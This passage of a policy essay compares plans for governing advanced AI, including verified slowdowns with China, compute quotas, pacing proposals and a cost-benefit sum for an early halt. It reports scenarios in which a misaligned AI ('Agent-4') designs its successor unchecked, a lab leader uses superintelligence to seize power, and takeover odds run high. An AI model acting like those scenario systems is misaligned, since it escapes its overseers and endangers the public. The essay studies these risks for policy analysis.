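|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's programme to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulate at home without a deal | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Race | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Long halt | Not in the comparison | Counted under "other" |

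The deal would also have to last. Dave Friedman's critical essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the team's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combining this with the estimated chance that governments sign the deal gives only a 2–8% chance that they sign it and it is still in good order a decade later. That figure understates the plan's value, since a deal that failed in its eighth year would still have been in force for eight years, but the deal has to run for eleven years to reach 2040.

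Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kokotajlo's answer that it is worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen. Lifland's figures support him, since they imply that making Plan A ten percentage points more likely and racing ten points less likely would lower the overall chance of an AI takeover by nearly five points. That would make a 90-page document well worth writing, if publishing it can shift the odds that far.

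### Pacing American companies first

Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He thinks Congress could more easily regulate American companies first, and that China would be more likely to sign once the United States could show it a working system. He also concedes that the AI researcher Richard Ngo may be right that the team's constant talk of a race with China helps make the race real.

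In August 2026 the team published a domestic proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Pacing means controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. The proposal has four options, which become harder to run but potentially better:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training.
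- **Compute quotas.** Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research. Only 5% would remain for making AI more capable.
- **A cap on AI researchers.** Companies could use AI in their own research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Each new model would then reach the public before it helped to build the next one.
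- **A risk limit.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

Regulators enforcing the quota for safety research would check only that companies publish it, because they would struggle to tell it from work that makes AI more capable. A company that used the quota for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

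The risk limit shows how bad the team thinks the situation is. In the team's worked example, racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and good regulation could cut that to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The resulting limit is roughly 1% per company per month. Three companies at that level would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

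The proposal also weakens the case for preparing first, because the team thinks the US government could require pacing today "with essentially no further preparation", using auditors inside the companies and the threat of harsh penalties. Preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective, but the obstacle within the US is a lack of political will.

Preparation matters much more between countries. The team estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, so a longer slowdown would need an agreement. Verification equipment would make that agreement possible to check and far less expensive, because both countries could keep serving customers throughout. Without the equipment, the two governments might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while to convince each other that they had stopped.

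### The Institute for Progress's assessment

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that promotes faster innovation, studied the employees' call for the tools to pace automated AI research. It found good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards automating AI research, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. It still concluded that some preparation is worthwhile now.

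IFP recommends 23 measures, most of which would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. For example, it wants Congress to give the government's AI testing institute at least $84 million a year, industry and government to build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify, and American officials to work with China on guidelines for very rapid AI progress. These steps would not slow any company down today.

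IFP proposes an "if-then" rule. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and where the limit lies. If a company crossed the limit, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power into safety research or products for customers. A measurement could then prompt action in place of a galvanizing incident. This would be a great advantage, because a measurement can come before anyone is hurt and people would have already agreed on what it meant.

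But IFP does not want the government to commit itself to acting on the guidelines. Crossing a limit would only prompt officials to consider a response. They would still need the will to slow down some of the world's most valuable companies because of a number in a technical report. The next president might also disregard what the previous president's experts had decided.

IFP also has a different motive from MIRI. It worries that a frightened public will demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres, and it wants better ones ready. Its version of pacing might allow AI to progress much faster than it does today. It would tighten controls on chip exports to China to give the United States more time and leverage, although Friedman lists relaxing those controls as one way that might help persuade China to cooperate. People who agree on the need to prepare can therefore be preparing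 for quite different policies.

### Does Plan A assume the hard part?

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. He argues that a shared fear of AI does not give two governments a bargain both can accept. China would want American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would refuse both. An agreement that protected the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

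He also doubts that a president could carry out the American side of the plan. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve treaties. "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus," he writes. In his view, the plan assumes that America can command industry as China does, and that China is as open to outside auditors as America is.

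The team can answer part of this. Kokotajlo says that many plans prove unworkable once someone writes them out in detail, and a scenario can test for this only if the government in it adopts the plan. This defends Plan A's design but doesn't make its adoption any more likely, and the low odds the team gives it suggest that they know this.

They also argue that the United States would give up little in the bargain. In their view, American companies guard their models so poorly that if the United States won the race to superhuman AI, spies might soon deliver it to China, and being first has little value anyway if nobody can control the result. An official who accepts these points has a reason to sign, but Trump and Bessent, who have both put staying ahead of China first, evidently don't accept them.

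Friedman supports preparation, including research into verification, better regulatory agencies, crisis hotlines and limited access to declared civilian data centres, and he would let these measures expand gradually. His criticism strengthens the case for starting early, because he notes that, by the team's own assessment, much of the core verification work has not begun or is behind schedule. Alexander thinks the verification technology would take one or two years to prepare, so a government that began in early 2027 might have it in 2028 or early 2029. That is close to the date by which Kokotajlo thinks AI research has a 50% chance of being fully automated.

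### Preparing instead of acting

A more practical worry is that preparation will replace action. A senator who has voted for a testing institute and a model data centre can tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI. Companies have a reason to support research into tools for slowing down if that research postpones rules requiring them to slow down. The AI Futures Project sees a similar danger in waiting for the right moment to start pacing, and warns that pacing "might not actually happen". The government might change its mind, or experts might not agree that AI had reached the dangerous level until it had passed the next one.

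The nuclear test ban is an uncomfortable precedent for preparing verification early. Since 1996, governments have built a worldwide network of stations to verify compliance with a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty has never come into force, because several countries whose approval it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Excellent verification did not create the will to ratify, but it made tests harder to hide, which helped governments that had already stopped testing trust one another.

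To prepare, the team recommends that government and companies immediately try out a small quota, with 5–20% of computing power going to published safety research. Auditors would learn how to check compliance, and companies would get used to having auditors on site. A later government could then raise the existing quota, which would take less political will than creating a regulator during a crisis. Members of the team disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but they all support such trials.

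Congress could go further and pass a law whose limits took effect automatically once AI crossed a measured threshold, unless legislators voted to stop them. Opponents would then have to win that vote during the emergency. But the companies would foresee this and fight the law from the start, so passing it would require much of the political will that preparation was supposed to make unnecessary. More modest preparations, such as research grants and guidelines, attract little opposition because they don't commit a future government to act.

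## What each plan does if no incident comes

Suppose AI keeps improving after December 2026 until it can do all of a leading company's research. Companies keep announcing impressive models, and officials see them. Models still misbehave in tests, but no worse than in the summer of 2026. Nobody dies in an AI disaster, no employee leaks an alarming memo, and if foreign spies steal a model, nobody finds out.

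If automation comes soon, it is quite likely to come before any large incident, since the earlier illustrative odds give a 64% chance of two years without one. If full automation arrived at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date, Trump would be president the whole time.

### A government project that starts too late

Aschenbrenner would expect the state to step in even without an incident. In *IV. The Project* he describes this as "not if but when", and asks whether officials will understand the situation a couple of years before the intelligence explosion or only in the middle of it. They would need those two years to run an emergency security programme, brief the people in charge and merge rival laboratories into one that works. If they step in only at the very end, he expects far more chaos, and spies to already have the secrets and the model weights.

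An undiscovered theft is the worst kind for this forecast, because America loses the model without the alarm in Congress that Aschenbrenner expects a discovery to cause. He argues that safety precautions at American companies would then matter little, because the Chinese and North Korean governments would decide how carefully to use their copies.

Aschenbrenner's dates leave little room for a late start. He puts the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence in 2030, so a government that started halfway through might have one year to do two years' work. It might also be unable to take over, because he finds it quite plausible that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence could overthrow the American government. He adds in a footnote that the employees could not prevent this by refusing to help, since AI would have replaced most of them. He doesn't apply this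 to his forecast, but it implies that the project is inevitable only if officials start early enough.

The one alternative he allows is ordinary regulation, which he writes may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. That exception depends on the pace of progress, so a lack of incidents would not make it apply.

### An uneasy White House without the leak

*AI 2027* has no branch without the leak, so how its officials would behave in this case must be inferred. The first change would come in February 2027, when China would steal Agent-2 without OpenBrain noticing, so the White House would never add military and intelligence staff to the company's security team or order cyberattacks on DeepCent. It would still see an early Agent-3 by May, and the speed of AI research would still frighten it in August.

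By then officials have plans for several emergencies, but each plan needs a trigger. They would give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain only if America's lead were in danger. OpenBrain's research is running much faster than DeepCent's, so the lead would probably grow. The President uses this plan in the slowdown ending because slowing down has erased OpenBrain's lead, so without the leak there might be no nationalization either.

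Officials and OpenBrain have also agreed to build an emergency shutdown system for data centres where someone detects suspicious activity. But OpenBrain would be responsible for detecting it, and its leaders treat the evidence against Agent-4 as circumstantial. China, knowing it is behind, approaches American diplomats about a treaty in August but gets nowhere, because Washington would rather extend its lead.

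The government might still learn about Agent-4 in private. It has been wiretapping OpenBrain's employees since August, so it could pick up the safety team's September memo before any newspaper did. Officials would then hear the company's case for continuing, without pressure from subpoenas or furious allies to stop. A president who refused to slow OpenBrain down in July would probably settle for closer monitoring. Agent-4 would then design its successor, much as in the race ending.

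### Persuasion with no second route

MIRI and ControlAI would keep campaigning. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against waiting for a warning shot, but they set no deadline for persuasion to work and suggest no alternative if it doesn't. MIRI's draft agreement has no deadline for signing either, and MIRI considers an American national project too dangerous to offer as a second-best plan.

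One reason not to name a date is that a deadline would suggest it was safe to continue AI development until then. In a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver can't see the edge but knows it gets closer every second, so perhaps it is time to brake. This is a good reason to brake now, but it doesn't tell a campaigner how long to hold out for a full halt before accepting something weaker.

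*A Narrow Path* likewise gives no date after which it would be too late to begin. Miotti's 2024 forecast of superintelligence in three to fifteen years implies a deadline between 2027 and 2039. One reader of the plan preferred a less demanding version that relied more on governments tightening rules when trouble appears. That version would be easier to pass, but without an incident governments would have little to react to and might leave the rules loose until companies had automated their research.

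A government that isn't alarmed might still accept part of the plan. Ministers could make an AI safety institute an independent regulator, as ControlAI wants, without believing that superintelligence is near. But they could leave out the licences and prohibitions, which are the parts that would stop anyone from building superintelligence. ControlAI would then have a regulator it could try to strengthen later, if there were time.

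### Planning for too little political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who later co-wrote Plan A, worked out what to do at different levels of political will. Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans, which share their letters but not all their details with those in *AI 2040*:

- **Plan A:** With strong international cooperation, the world spends about ten years on safety and develops AI slowly.
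- **Plan B:** The American government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work.
- **Plan C:** A leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment, then hurriedly hands the work over to AI.
- **Plan D:** A small team inside a company gets what safety research it can out of the AIs with limited computing power.
- **Plan E:** Hardly anyone makes an effort, and the priority is to create more political will.

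Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If no incident comes, Plan D looks the most likely of the five, or Plan C at a company whose leaders are worried. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes stop for a week or two on its own, though both pauses followed a scare. Plan D is a real fallback because a small team can carry it out without help from Congress or China, but that team would have to do the work that Plan A gives the world ten years to do.

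In *AI 2040*, Plan D describes what happens if the president promises light regulation and the companies race. They automate coding in early 2030 and reach superintelligence a year later. According to Hamamoto, the team estimates that researchers would do 200 person-years of safety work under Plan D, compared with a million under Plan A. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo."

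In two of the team's other plans, the president tries harder. In Plan C the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company heads and to China. The talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance and the US won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company pauses reluctantly, then starts again as its rivals catch up. In Plan B the president merges the laboratories, much as Aschenbrenner recommends, and sabotages China's programme. By 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to the AIs or to escalate towards war. Neither president needs a disaster to take AI seriously, so a lack of alarm can't be the only obstacle to a deal.

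A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that most politicians would think of a deal with China. The reader argued that they see AI and China as separate problems, and would connect the two only if they had already accepted the idea of a race to superintelligence. A candidate who worries about AI's effect on jobs, for example, has no obvious reason to seek a deal with China.

Domestic limits would not need China's agreement. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that the leading companies spend around half their computing power on AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race considerably. Congress could require such a cut and defend it as a way to lower prices for customers, who would get much of the freed computing power. That makes it the most plausible measure in any of these plans if no incident comes, although the companies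 would fight it.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | Trigger | Smallest event that might be enough | Dependence on an incident | Action without one | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Officials recognize what AI can do | A capability milestone, perhaps shown in private | Harm or theft only speeds it up | The state steps in late | A rival has the weights, or a company is too powerful to take over (inferred) |
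| *AI 2027* | A leaked memo | One credible disclosure of misalignment | Nearly required for useful oversight | Tighter security and faster research (inferred) | Agent-5 starts work in November 2027 (inferred) |
| MIRI's halt | Leaders understand the danger | A near miss that convinces a president (inferred) | Almost certainly required if time is short | More persuasion | Someone builds superintelligence, at an unknown date |
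| *A Narrow Path* | Legislators learn of the danger | A near miss or small accident that frightens a president (inferred) | Required in America if time is short and the president resists | More briefings | Superintelligence arrives before American licensing (inferred) |
| Plan A | Repeated capability milestones and an election | Milestones without deaths | Milestones probably required, harm not | Domestic limits, or a race | Companies automate research before a deal, in 2030 in the scenario |

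In most of these cases, a plan could fail without the public noticing. The automation of AI research might look from outside like ordinary commercial success for the companies, and campaigners could go on collecting signatures for months after it was too late. IFP's proposal to agree on measurable limits in advance would help, because campaigners could at least learn from a test result whether a limit had been crossed.

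### Which mistake would cost more

Scott Alexander supports slowing down, but *Introducing Plan A* also includes a strong argument against doing it too readily. He argues that stopping technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. Limited restrictions cause poverty and deaths that progress would have prevented, and extensive ones can trap a civilization in pessimism and fights over a fixed supply of wealth. A rule against unjustified restrictions wouldn't prevent this, because everyone who wants to block a technology thinks their own case is the exception.

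The mistake would also be hard to discover. Voters can't tell which patients an uninvented drug would have saved. And if a halt bars researchers from training stronger models, they can't show that those models would have been harmless.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should avoid overregulating now while building the ability to regulate well "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed." They think some policies can reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. But if no incident comes, the need may never become clear, and a government that had built this ability would not use it. Their best answer is that competent officials would need less dramatic evidence, because they could read test results that today's governments never see.

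That answer works only if there is time to collect the evidence and then act on it. Dario Amodei has similarly favoured starting with transparency rules and adding stricter ones once the evidence is available. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he expected powerful AI within one or two years. California passed its transparency law almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and a stricter law based on what it revealed would take longer still.

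The strongest reason to act early is that governments can lift a needless halt but could not take back control from a hostile superintelligence. This doesn't justify a halt regardless of the harm it causes, because a halt could delay cures, and the resulting deaths would also be irreversible.

An invented example shows how much depends on the time left. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that an early halt would halve the loss, saving 50 of every 100 people. If the danger isn't real, the halt costs *C* lives per 100 by delaying progress. Suppose also that a government that waits would halt after any incident that came early enough. Waiting then loses lives only when the danger is real and no such incident comes. Acting early is better if:

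0.2 × (chance of no timely incident) × (50 − *C*) > 0.8 × *C*

Under the earlier illustrative odds, the chance of no timely incident is 90% with two years left, 46% with five and 15% with ten. An early halt is then worth it if it leads to the loss of fewer than about 9 lives per 100 with two years left, 5 with five years left, or 2 with ten.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If a needless halt delayed a cure by ten years, about 100 million more people would die, or a little over 1 in 100 people alive today. That share is below all three limits. Someone who expects superintelligence to end nearly all death from disease and old age would put the toll at up to 600 million, or about 7 in 100. For that person, an early halt makes sense only on the shortest timeline.

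The chance of the danger being real matters even more. If it is 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 5, the limit with two years left falls to just under 1 life per 100, and even delaying the cancer cure would lose more lives than that. A milder measure, such as a cap on computing power for AI research, would delay cures by less than a halt, so even a sceptic might find it worthwhile. But it would also save fewer lives if the danger is real.
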